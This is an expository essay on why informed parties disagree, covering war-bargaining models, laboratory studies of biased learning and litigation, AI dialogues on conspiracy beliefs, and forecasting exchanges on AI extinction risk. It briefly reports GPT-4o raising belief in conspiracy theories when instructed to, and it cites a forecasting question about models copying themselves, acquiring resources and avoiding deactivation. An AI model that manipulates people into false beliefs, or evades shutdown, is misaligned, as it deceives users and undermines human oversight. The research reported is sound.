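War has the same arithmetic as a trial. Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 1 to each of them. A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war, B thinks it has a 60% chance, and fighting would cost each of them 0.1. A expects 0.6 from war and B expects 0.5. No division of the territory gives both what they expect, because those amounts add up to 1.1. In general, there is no settlement that both prefer to war when

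A's estimate + B's estimate − 1 > A's cost + B's cost

Here the left-hand side is 0.3 and the right-hand side is 0.2. Political scientists call it mutual optimism when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1. Under the formula, a little mutual optimism need not rule out peace, because the costs of war leave some room for a deal.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked how rational leaders could get into this position. If both states agreed that A had a 50% chance of winning, any division that gave A between 0.4 and 0.6 would leave both better off than a war. The costs of fighting create such a range whenever the states agree on the odds, can divide what they are fighting over and do not enjoy gambling. Saying that each side expected to gain from a war therefore explains little, because it leaves open why they missed bargains that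 would have given both of them more.

Fearon considers three reasons why leaders' estimates might conflict. Leaders may be carried away by emotion, for instance by believing their own speeches about the courage of their soldiers. War may be so complicated that each side's analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts. Or each side may have private information about its weapons, plans or allies. Fearon counts only private information as a fully rational reason, because he accepts the Harsanyi doctrine. Someone who rejects that doctrine can also count honest disagreement about how wars work as a rational cause of war.

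Private information alone does not explain war, since leaders could avoid fighting by mistake if they shared what they know. Fearon argues that they have reasons to lie. A state gets better terms if it seems stronger or more determined than it is, so its rivals discount what it says. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect.

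States may also hide their strength, because an enemy who knows their plans can prepare for them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even, so the two estimates added up to nearly 1.5. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about how far its own army had improved. Fearon attributes much of the disagreement to this private knowledge. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan would not dare to attack.

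He also shows that states can fight even if they agree about the odds of winning. If A doesn't know how much B minds the losses a war would bring, A may demand a little too much and provoke a war that neither wanted. Disagreement about who would win is therefore one of several possible causes of war.

### Fighting as a test of beliefs

If two states disagree about who would win a war, battles provide evidence. *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam, 2004) models two states that start with different priors about who would win if they fought to the end. The advantage shifts back and forth between them as a random walk, and they can bargain while they fight.

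A simplified version shows how fighting can create room for a deal. Treat a state's chance of winning the war as equal to its chance of winning each battle. Suppose A starts as though it had won seven battles out of ten, and B as though it had won six out of ten. Each adds every new battle to its record. After t battles, the two estimates add up to more than 1 by

3 / (10 + t)

This excess shrinks by the same amount whoever wins a battle, because a victory always lowers the loser's estimate by more than it raises the winner's. With combined costs of 0.2, the excess falls below the costs after the sixth battle, making a settlement possible. The state that has won more battles can then demand better terms.

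Smith and Stam's model predicts that nations that have fought a long war are less likely to fight over their next dispute than nations that have fought a short one. It also predicts that if they do fight again, the longer and costlier the earlier war was, the shorter the next one is likely to be. Both predictions make sense if nations keep what they learned in the earlier war.

Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected that explaining a war by different priors is nearly a tautology, like explaining it by a taste for fighting. They would prefer an account of where the different beliefs came from. They also pointed out that parties with a common prior can draw different conclusions from the same news if they have different private information. In one of their examples, both countries give A a one-third chance of winning, and then both learn that one possible state of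 the world is false. A had already ruled that state out, so it keeps its estimate, while B raises its own to one half.

In their reply, *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”* (2006), Smith and Stam defended different priors as a useful way to study how rational opponents might settle a disagreement by fighting. The charge that this explanation is tautological is too strong, because their model implies that a long war makes the next one less likely, which a mere taste for fighting would not imply. But the model takes the original disagreement as given, and anyone who wants to prevent that disagreement would need to know its source.

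### The argument that mutual optimism cannot cause war

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, went further and argued that mutual optimism will not lead rational states with a common prior to fight. They begin with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. The players can then agree to a contest in which the one with the higher roll wins one unit from the other. Each also pays a small fee if both agree to the contest, but nobody pays anything if either refuses.

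Suppose Alice plans to play with a 4, 5 or 6. Bob would reason in the same way, so if he agrees to play, he must have at least a 4. Alice can then at best tie with a 4, so she should refuse with one, and so should Bob. Now anyone who agrees must have a 5 or a 6, so a 5 can at best tie, and they should refuse with that too. Only a 6 against a 6 is left, and they should refuse that as well, because it is a certain tie and still costs the fee. So they never play, whatever they roll.

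The theorem for war applies the same reasoning to any private information. Let W be the set of situations in which the two states fight. Since the outbreak of war is public, both know when they are in W. Each must expect at least as much from fighting as from the settlement it could have had, so averaging over W gives

A's chance of winning ≥ A's share in a settlement + A's cost of war

and the same for B. With a common prior, both states use the same weights for these averages. Their chances of winning then add up to 1, and so do their shares in the settlement. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 ≥ 1 + the costs of war, which is impossible. The step resembles the no-trade theorem for markets: a willing opponent is bad news about one's own chances.

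Fey and Ramsay extended the result to leaders who ignore some kinds of bad news, but acknowledge that it can fail if states have different priors. Suppose the states with estimates of 70% and 60% have no private information. If the available settlement gives A 0.55 and B 0.45, both prefer to fight. A learns nothing from B's willingness to fight, because A already knew B's estimate and considers it a mistake.

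They also proved that any finite model in which states have different priors predicts the same behaviour as some model in which the states share a prior but process their information imperfectly. The choice between the two models is therefore largely a matter of taste, and a record of what two states did in a crisis could not show whether they had different priors or shared one and reasoned badly.

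### Who can impose peace

The theorem also assumes that war occurs only if both sides consent. Either state can choose a settlement instead, and the terms do not depend on which state asked for it or on what either state did in the crisis. Fey and Ramsay adopted these assumptions to isolate optimism from other causes of war. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2010) replied that the assumptions alone produce the result.

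Slantchev and Tarar's counterexample has no uncertainty in it. Each state has an even chance of winning and would lose 1/4 by fighting, so war is worth 1/4 to each. The settlement gives A 4/5 and B 1/5. B would rather fight, but Fey and Ramsay's rules let A impose the settlement. The result is peace, and optimism plays no part in it. In an ordinary crisis, B could attack, so A would have to offer it at least 1/4. Slantchev and Tarar conclude that a sensible model must require both sides to agree to the terms of peace as well as to war. They also found that the theorem fails if a state gets even slightly better terms by standing firm in just one situation.

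In their own model, A makes a single offer and B either accepts it or fights. Suppose B has a 70% chance of winning if it is strong and a 40% chance if it is weak, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory by fighting. B knows whether it is strong, but A thinks there is a 40% chance that it is. A strong B will accept an offer of at least 0.6 of the territory, and a weak B will accept at least 0.3. If A offers 0.6, it is sure of peace and keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when B is weak and gets an expected 0.2 from war when B is strong, for an average of 0.5. A therefore makes the lower offer and accepts a 40% risk of war. War can happen in this model even though the two states share a prior.

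Fey and Ramsay had already answered this kind of example. When B refuses the low offer, A learns that B is strong. A would now rather concede 0.6 than fight, but the rules do not allow a second offer. So the two sides are not both optimistic when the war begins, and a hotline between them might have prevented it. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if A always used the hotline to raise its offer after a refusal, a weak B would refuse too, and A would learn nothing from the refusal. B can show that it is strong only by taking a risk that a weak state would not take. They add that if B could have three or more levels of strength, A might still be optimistic after the first refusal.

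Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, then disputed the claim that war occurs in this model exactly when both sides are optimistic. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic when it is confident enough to make the low offer, which makes the claim true almost by definition. When A is already that confident, greater optimism makes war less likely. If A's estimate that B is strong falls from 40% to 10%, the risk of war falls to 10% as well. Fey and Ramsay tried four definitions of mutual optimism and found that none was both necessary and sufficient for war. When both sides have private information, war can occur even if both are almost completely pessimistic, because a state that is slightly stronger than it might have been wants to prove it by demanding more.

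Much of this dispute is about what it means for optimism to cause a war. Fey and Ramsay count it as a cause only if both sides still prefer to fight when the war starts, while Slantchev and Tarar require only that earlier optimism led the two sides to risk war. The second sense is closer to what historians usually mean by a cause. Neither argument gives a reason to expect peace between two states that start from different priors, because Fey and Ramsay's proof needs a common prior and Slantchev and Tarar were defending optimism as a cause of war.

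### Shared goals and different theories

People who work together often want the same result and disagree only about how to get it, unlike two states that would quarrel over territory even if they agreed about everything else. *Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations* (Hirsch, 2016) models a principal and an agent, such as a politician and a civil servant, who share a goal but disagree about how to achieve it.

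Suppose Ada hires a mechanic to stop her press from jamming. She is 80% sure it needs oil, and he is 80% sure it needs new rollers. If she orders him to oil it, he will think the work is pointless and do it carelessly. Their disagreement reduces his effort, even though he wants the press to work as much as she does.

It also weakens the evidence. Suppose the right repair works 90% of the time if the mechanic does it well and 30% if he does it carelessly, while the wrong repair works 10% of the time either way. If he oils the press carelessly and it keeps jamming, the likelihood ratio against oil is only 90/70, or about 1.3. If Ada lets him fit new rollers, he will do it well, and if the press still jams, the likelihood ratio against rollers is 90/10, or 9. His confidence in rollers would then drop from 80% to 31%, and he would be willing to try oil properly.

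This is one reason why, in *Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations*, the principal often defers to the agent. Letting him follow his own theory motivates him and makes the outcome more informative. Ada expects the rollers to fail, so she also expects the experiment to move the mechanic toward her view. She expects his confidence in rollers to average 48% afterwards, while he expects it to average 80%, where it is now. Like the owners who wait for the dealer, Ada and the mechanic can both welcome a test because each expects it to prove them right.

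Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, use the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy. Different priors give the politician an extra reason to run experiments. If she starts out more hopeful about the policy than he does, she can expect a test to raise his confidence on average, which she could not expect if they shared a prior.

Hirsch applied the idea of persuading through failure to fights among US Republicans over how to cut government spending. In *Why political disagreements over how the world works may be easier to solve than those over goals*, he concedes that the strategy may not have worked. The factions may also have had different goals from the start, since their members had to win re-election in very different districts. Outsiders can easily confuse disputes over goals with disputes over how the world works, and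 an experiment helps only if the parties want the same thing.

Organisations can also deal with such disagreements by deciding who is in charge. The economist Eric Van den Steen studied this in two 2010 papers, *Disagreement and the Allocation of Control* and *Interpersonal Authority in a Theory of the Firm*, in which the parties openly hold different priors. Suppose Ada and Ben each believe that running the press their own way would earn $100 more a week, and Ada receives 80% of the profits. Control is worth $80 a week to her and $20 to Ben, so she can buy it from him at a price they both accept. Control therefore tends to go to whoever has the larger stake in the result.

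Pay affects whether an employee will obey someone he thinks is wrong. If the mechanic gets a large share of the profits, he expects to lose money by following an order he considers a mistake, so he has a reason to ignore it. On a fixed wage he expects to lose nothing by obeying, and the threat of dismissal is enough to make him obey. Van den Steen uses this to explain why firms often pay employees fixed wages. But a fixed wage also gives Ada's mechanic less reason to do the job well.

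## Laboratory experiments on agreement and impasse

The agreement theorems assume that people update correctly on what they learn, and most of the conflict models take the parties' optimism as given. In a laboratory, researchers control what each participant knows, so they can measure how well people learn from each other. They can also test whether two people who have read the same facts still expect different outcomes from a dispute.

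### Learning from other people

McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and Private Information*, tested the process by which ideal reasoners are supposed to reach agreement. Participants acted on private information, the experimenters published a statistic summarising everyone's actions, and the participants acted again. Perfect Bayesians who repeat this should end up with beliefs that are common knowledge and reflect everything the group knows.

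Suppose, for example, that an urn is equally likely to be two-thirds red or one-third red, and three people each draw one ball in private. Those who draw red put the chance that the urn is mostly red at 67%, and those who draw white put it at 33%. If two draw red and one draws white, the average of their estimates is 56%. Once this average is published, each person can work out what the group drew. One red cancels the white, which leaves one red, so all three should now say 67%. People who just move towards the average will give estimates that are too low.

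McKelvey and Page found that the theory roughly predicted what participants did, but that participants drew weaker inferences than perfect Bayesians would and pooled only part of their information. This may be because they failed to work out what the public number revealed, or because they doubted that the others were reasoning well enough for it to reveal much.

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) allows for such doubts. It combines 13 experiments in which players take turns to guess, for example, which of two urns the experimenter is using. Each player sees a private signal and all the earlier guesses. Suppose signals are right two-thirds of the time and the first two players both choose urn A. If they followed their signals, a third player whose signal favours B should usually choose A, because two signals outweigh one. Rather than assume that they did, Weizsäcker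 used the records of the experiments to calculate when following others was the better choice.

When players would have done better to follow others and contradict their own signal, they failed to do so more than half the time. The average player contradicted her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although any odds above even would have justified it. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker (2008) calculated that players earned 53% of the possible payoffs in these situations. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2013) confirmed the error with an improved measure but found that it was significantly smaller. Players therefore trusted others less than the others' record justified.

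Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, ran an experiment in which participants did not have to interpret other people's choices. They asked 500 people in Chennai, India, to guess how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red, when every number from 4 to 16 was equally likely. Participants could base each guess on two sets of draws from the urn, each with one, five or nine draws. In the control condition, participants made both sets themselves. In the main treatment, a partner made one of them, and the two could talk face to face before each made a private guess. The experimenters picked one guess at random and paid both partners for its accuracy, so neither gained anything by hiding or ignoring information. A perfect guess earned each of them 105 rupees, nearly a third of an average day's earnings.

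Conlon and colleagues compared how much participants changed their guesses about an urn in response to balls they drew themselves and balls their partners drew. The two responses should be equal, since a ball gives the same information about the urn whoever draws it, but participants responded 54% less to their partners' draws.

Poor conversation could have caused this, so in other treatments the experimenter told participants what their partners had drawn. In a second experiment, with 292 adults, some participants sat beside their partners and watched them draw. A third experiment took place online with 4,489 participants in the United Kingdom and the United States.

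| How participants learned the partner's draws | How much less they responded to them than to their own |
|---|---|
| By talking to the partner | 54% |
| From the experimenter | 87% |
| From the experimenter, then by talking to the partner | 46% |
| By watching the partner draw | 41% |
| Online, after clicking to make their own draws | 17–19% |
| Online, without clicking for any draws | 4% |

The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the others are imprecise, so the ranking of the treatments matters less than the fact that the gap persisted even when people saw the balls for themselves. Distrust of the partner can't easily explain that. The online results suggest that people give extra weight to evidence they acted to get. In the online experiment, 77% said they had treated both sets of draws alike, yet these people still responded 15% less to their partner's draws.

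This bias can stop two people from agreeing even when they share a prior and all their evidence. Suppose each ball doubles the odds for its colour, Ada has drawn two more reds than whites, and Ben has drawn two more whites than reds. The draws cancel, so both should say 50%. If each gives the other's draws half the weight of their own, Ada says 67% and Ben says 33%. They have nothing left to tell each other, and their disagreement can be common knowledge. Aumann's theorem rules this out only for people who update correctly. With enough draws from the same urn, however, both would still approach the truth.

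The bias also varies between people. In *Learning in the Household* (2026), Conlon and colleagues ran an experiment with married couples in India. Wives gave their husbands' information the same weight as their own, while husbands gave their wives' information only half as much weight as their own, even when it was communicated perfectly. When couples decided jointly, they gave both spouses' information equal weight. A group may therefore use its evidence better by deciding together than by talking and then deciding separately.

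People also learn too slowly about politics, a less neutral subject than urns. Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, estimated that people update their beliefs about political facts at about 73% of the rate that Bayes' rule requires. They learned almost perfectly from information that fitted their earlier beliefs, but less well from information that did not. People who learn slowly can still converge, as long as the evidence moves them all in the same direction.

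### When mixed evidence drives people apart

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) provides the best-known evidence that people's views can move in opposite directions after reading the same studies. The experimenters gave 48 students, half supporters and half opponents of capital punishment, summaries of two studies on whether it deters murder. One study found that it does, and the other that it doesn't. The experimenters swapped the two studies' methods for half the students, so that each method supported deterrence equally often. Both sides thought the study they agreed with was better done, and both said that reading the two studies had strengthened their original views.

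The students' ratings of the studies are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because a surprising result is a reason to suspect a study's method. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She thinks that any study has a 50% chance of being sound, that a sound study gives the right answer, and that an unsound one gives either answer with equal probability. She should then raise the chance that a study is sound to 62% if it finds deterrence, and lower it to 29% if it finds none.

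But reading both studies should not make her surer of deterrence. The favourable study multiplies her odds by 3 and the unfavourable one divides them by 3, so she ends where she began, at 80%. That calculation already includes her suspicion of the unfavourable study. If the students' views really became more extreme, something else must explain it.

It is also uncertain whether the participants' views became more extreme, because the experimenters asked them how much their opinions had changed instead of comparing those opinions before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found that people reported becoming more extreme although direct measurements showed little sign of it. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments, one on capital punishment, and found that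 people on opposite sides generally moved in the direction of the evidence they read. Mixed evidence probably polarises people less often than the fame of the 1979 experiment suggests.

When belief polarization does occur, it may still be rational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*, compared simple models of how a hypothesis and a piece of evidence might be connected. Two people who share a model can move their beliefs in opposite directions if the evidence also depends on another factor about which they disagree, as Ada and Ben disagreed about what the lamp on their press meant.

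In *Apparent Bias*, Benoît and Dubra (2019) explain why such people would tend to move towards the side they already favour. In one of their examples, safety systems contain an accident at a nuclear plant, which reassures supporters of nuclear power and alarms opponents. Suppose there are two theories about such accidents. Under the first, a contained accident is a sign of good safety systems, and the chance of one in a given year is 80% if nuclear power is safe and 20% if it is dangerous. Under the second, it is a sign of poor maintenance, and the chances are reversed. Ada is 90% confident in the first theory and Ben is 90% confident in the second. Both start out 50% confident that nuclear power is safe.

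After one contained accident, Ada is at 74% and Ben is at 26%. After another the next year, they are at 85% and 15%. A psychologist who met them between the two accidents would classify Ada as a supporter and Ben as an opponent, and would then see each interpret the second accident in favour of their own side. Their theories about accidents produced both their opinions and their interpretations, but to the psychologist it would look as if their opinions had biased their interpretations.

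This shows that polarisation does not prove irrationality, though it leaves open whether the students in 1979 were rational, since nobody measured their further beliefs about crime research. Benoît and Dubra's explanation is most convincing when a reader can identify the further factor and explain why people came to disagree about it.

*Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) gives an explanation that does not require different models. Some searches produce clear evidence when they succeed and unclear evidence when they fail. In Dorst's example, you try to work out whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word. If you find a word, you know that it can. If you don't, there may be no word or you may have missed it, and you may be unsure how strongly your failure suggests that there is none.

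Suppose half the strings are completable, and people find the word in half of those. Someone who fails to find a word should lower her probability that the string is completable from 50% to 33%, and her probability will then average 50% over many strings, as it should. If she is unsure how good she is at the task and lowers it only to 45%, it will average 59%. Searching still makes her more accurate, reducing her expected squared error from 0.25 to about 0.18. So a person can gain accuracy from every search while her beliefs drift in a predictable direction. In the same way, if supporters of capital punishment look for flaws mainly in studies that find no deterrence, they will find some, and they will be unsure what to conclude when they find none.

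Critics can reply that she should correct for a drift she can foresee. If she knows that she misses half the words, she has no good reason to stop at 45%. Dorst's argument depends on the claim that a rational person can be unsure what her own evidence supports, which standard Bayesian theory does not allow. That claim is plausible for a person judging a complicated study of crime, but less plausible for someone who has done a hundred word puzzles and seen her score.

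*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a later experiment, from 1984, in which Lord, Lepper and Preston found that telling people to "consider the opposite" eliminated the biased reading of evidence. Such a simple instruction should have changed little if people had already been interpreting the studies correctly by their own models. The result makes more sense if they had been looking for flaws on one side only, as Dorst supposes.

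### Two readings of one court case

Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues studied how biased reading affects bargaining, using a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student plays the plaintiff and another the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and other documents from a real case in Texas, and each knows that the other has read them. They also know that a judge has read the same material and decided on an award, but they aren't told the amount, which was $30,560.

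Before they negotiate, each party privately predicts the judge's award, with a reward for accuracy, and says what settlement would be fair. They then have six five-minute rounds to settle, and each loses $5,000 in legal fees for every round that passes without a settlement. If they never settle, the judge's award applies. The sums are in experimental dollars, worth one real dollar per 10,000 according to Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006).

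*A Behavioral Approach to Law and Economics* (Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler, 1998) reports that in the first of these studies, plaintiffs' predictions of the award were on average $14,527 higher than defendants', and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, so the two groups should have had the same information and, on average, the same priors. The gap must have come from the roles. Psychologists call this self-serving bias, which here means reading the facts in favour of one's own side.

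The pairs whose predictions were furthest apart were the most likely to fail to settle. This did not prove that the bias caused the failures, because quarrelsome people might make extreme predictions and also refuse to compromise. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) therefore varied when participants learned their roles. Some knew their roles before they read the case, while others read it, predicted the award and judged what was fair before they learned which side they were on (Landeo, *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, 2014).

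When participants learned their roles before reading the evidence, plaintiffs' predictions were on average $18,555 higher than defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles after reading it, the gap was $6,936 and only 6% failed. All the participants knew their roles by the time they negotiated, so most of the failures came from reading the evidence with a side already in mind, rather than just from having a side to argue for. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got results largely in line with the original.

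Reading with a side in mind made people more optimistic about the judge and also gave the two sides different ideas of a fair settlement, and the experiment does not separate these effects. Optimism alone does not seem to explain the failures to settle. In a later experiment with the same case, the predictions of the pairs who failed to settle were $41,800 apart on average, but each of these pairs paid a total of $50,000 in fees that they could have avoided by settling in the first round. So on average, there was an early settlement that both sides, by their own predictions, would have preferred to waiting for the judge. Perhaps they refused terms they thought unfair, or each expected the other to give way, as in Yildiz's models. By the last round they had already spent the fees, so settling would have saved nothing more.

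*Creating Convergence* reports that later experiment, which tested a remedy on 49 pairs of business students. Their results counted towards their grades in a negotiation class. Half the students read a short warning that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list the weaknesses in theirs.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
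| Average gap between predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

One group had nine failures to settle and the other had one, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. The warning alone probably did little, because the same researchers had found earlier that merely telling people about the bias had no effect. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think themselves immune.

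Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have taken the list as a hint that they should settle. The students also had no clients, no reputation to protect and no later cases to think about. Real litigants have all of these, and much more time to become attached to their side of the story.

### Answering a person's own reasons

Listing the weaknesses in one's case addresses a person's particular reasons for a belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, used a language model to do something similar. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation.

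Participants' confidence in their theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. People in a control group, who talked to the model about something unrelated, barely changed their minds. A professional fact-checker judged more than 99% of a sample of the model's claims to be true. Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards, but about a quarter did not. Many people who seem immune to evidence may never have met anyone who knew enough to answer their particular reasons.

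Later experiments tested why the conversations worked. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so special trust in machines does not explain their effect. In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand changed the model's instructions and found that the conversations largely stopped working when the model had to persuade people without facts.

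However, the same method can spread false beliefs. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. When told to argue for the theory, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. A participant who comes to agree with the model may therefore have moved away from the truth. The misled participants mostly recovered after a further conversation that corrected the false claims, and the model became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

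## Forecasting exchanges between people who disagreed about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together experts and skilled forecasters who disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction, and had them state probabilities and argue at length. Neither side could look up the answer, and their knowledge was more evenly matched than in the conspiracy theory conversations, where the model knew far more about the subject than the people it persuaded. These exchanges met many of the conditions of the agreement theorems, although nothing guaranteed that the participants shared a common prior, so they are a good test of whether informed people converge in practice.

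### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Teams competed for cash prizes for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited explanations that would persuade others "in the right direction". Rewarding accuracy is a better incentive than a debating prize, which a team could win by misleading people, but nobody can yet check which direction is right for forecasts about 2100.

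The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave it a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* defines a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

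Perhaps the participants had not argued enough. Scott Alexander wrote in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill should have let them converge on good predictions. He also suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions.

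### Eight weeks on one question

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this explanation in a second exchange, held in April and May 2023 and reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

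The sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each tried to summarise the other's view and find questions that might change their minds.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
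| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean forecast at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean forecast at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even at the end, the most worried sceptic gave a lower probability than the least worried member of the concerned group. The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

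Argument produced only part of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. One of the six cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, which is closer to an argument. Five sceptics raised their forecasts on reflection and four lowered them.

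Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, each group's account of the other's case closely matched what the other group wrote. The concerned participants knew, for example, that sceptics thought killing every human would be very hard and thought the case for AI risk had little real-world evidence. Some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is.

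### How much a question could settle

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers might change someone's forecast for 2100. Most would have an answer by 2030. For the most promising, each participant estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the risk of catastrophe if it was. These estimates determine the risk after a no, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%, gives a yes a 35% chance, and would raise her estimate to 28% after a yes. After a no, she must lower it to about 15.7%.

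Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions in two ways. A question's value of information is how far one person should expect the answer to move her:

value of information = P(yes) × D(risk if yes, risk now) + P(no) × D(risk if no, risk now)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives changes in small probabilities more weight than simple subtraction does. They compared each score with the score of a crystal ball that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's question scores about 2% as much as the crystal ball. The best question for each individual participant typically scored about 5% as much for concerned participants and almost 10% for sceptics.

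A question's value of discrimination is how far its answer should shrink the gap between two people. The best question by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. There were 121 ways to pair a sceptic with a concerned participant, and for 49 of them this was the question that should narrow the gap most. Blake and Yael, the aliases of one fairly typical pair, gave these forecasts:

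| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance of a yes at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. The scoring method combines these into 22%. At that probability, the expected gap between them once the answer is known is about 21.7 points, one point smaller than now. On the logarithmic scale used for scoring, the answer should remove about 5% of their disagreement.

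A yes would leave them further apart in percentage points. The expected narrowing comes from the likelier case, in which METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried. Whether to expect any narrowing depends on whose probabilities one uses. Like anyone who updates correctly, Yael expects the answer to leave Yael's own forecast unchanged on average, and expects the gap to stay at 22.7 points. Blake thinks a yes is less likely and expects Yael to come down to about 21%. Similarly, Ada and her mechanic each expected the repair to prove them right.

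A single question could in principle have narrowed the disagreement far more. If two people agreed that catastrophe was very likely after explosive economic growth and very unlikely without it, and disagreed only about whether the growth would come, finding out whether it came would settle nearly all of their disagreement. The 5% figure therefore suggests that the groups' disagreement was mostly not about the near-term events they considered. The figure is still rough, because participants gave most of these forecasts in about ten minutes each and nobody asked them what they would think if several surprising things happened together. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 more questions, so better cruxes may exist.

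Learning the answers to some questions would widen the disagreement between the groups. For each group, the most informative question that would be settled before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Alignment researchers study how to make AI do what people intend. If several leading ones halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same. But a halving is unlikely, and the concerned group would become more worried if it didn't happen, so learning the answer should widen the typical gap by about 10%.

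Participants also disagreed about what explosive growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought that a year of world economic growth above 15% before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others took it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. This is the same kind of disagreement as the one about the lamp on the printing press. Members of both camps disagreed among themselves about it.

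### Near-agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over a much longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
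| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

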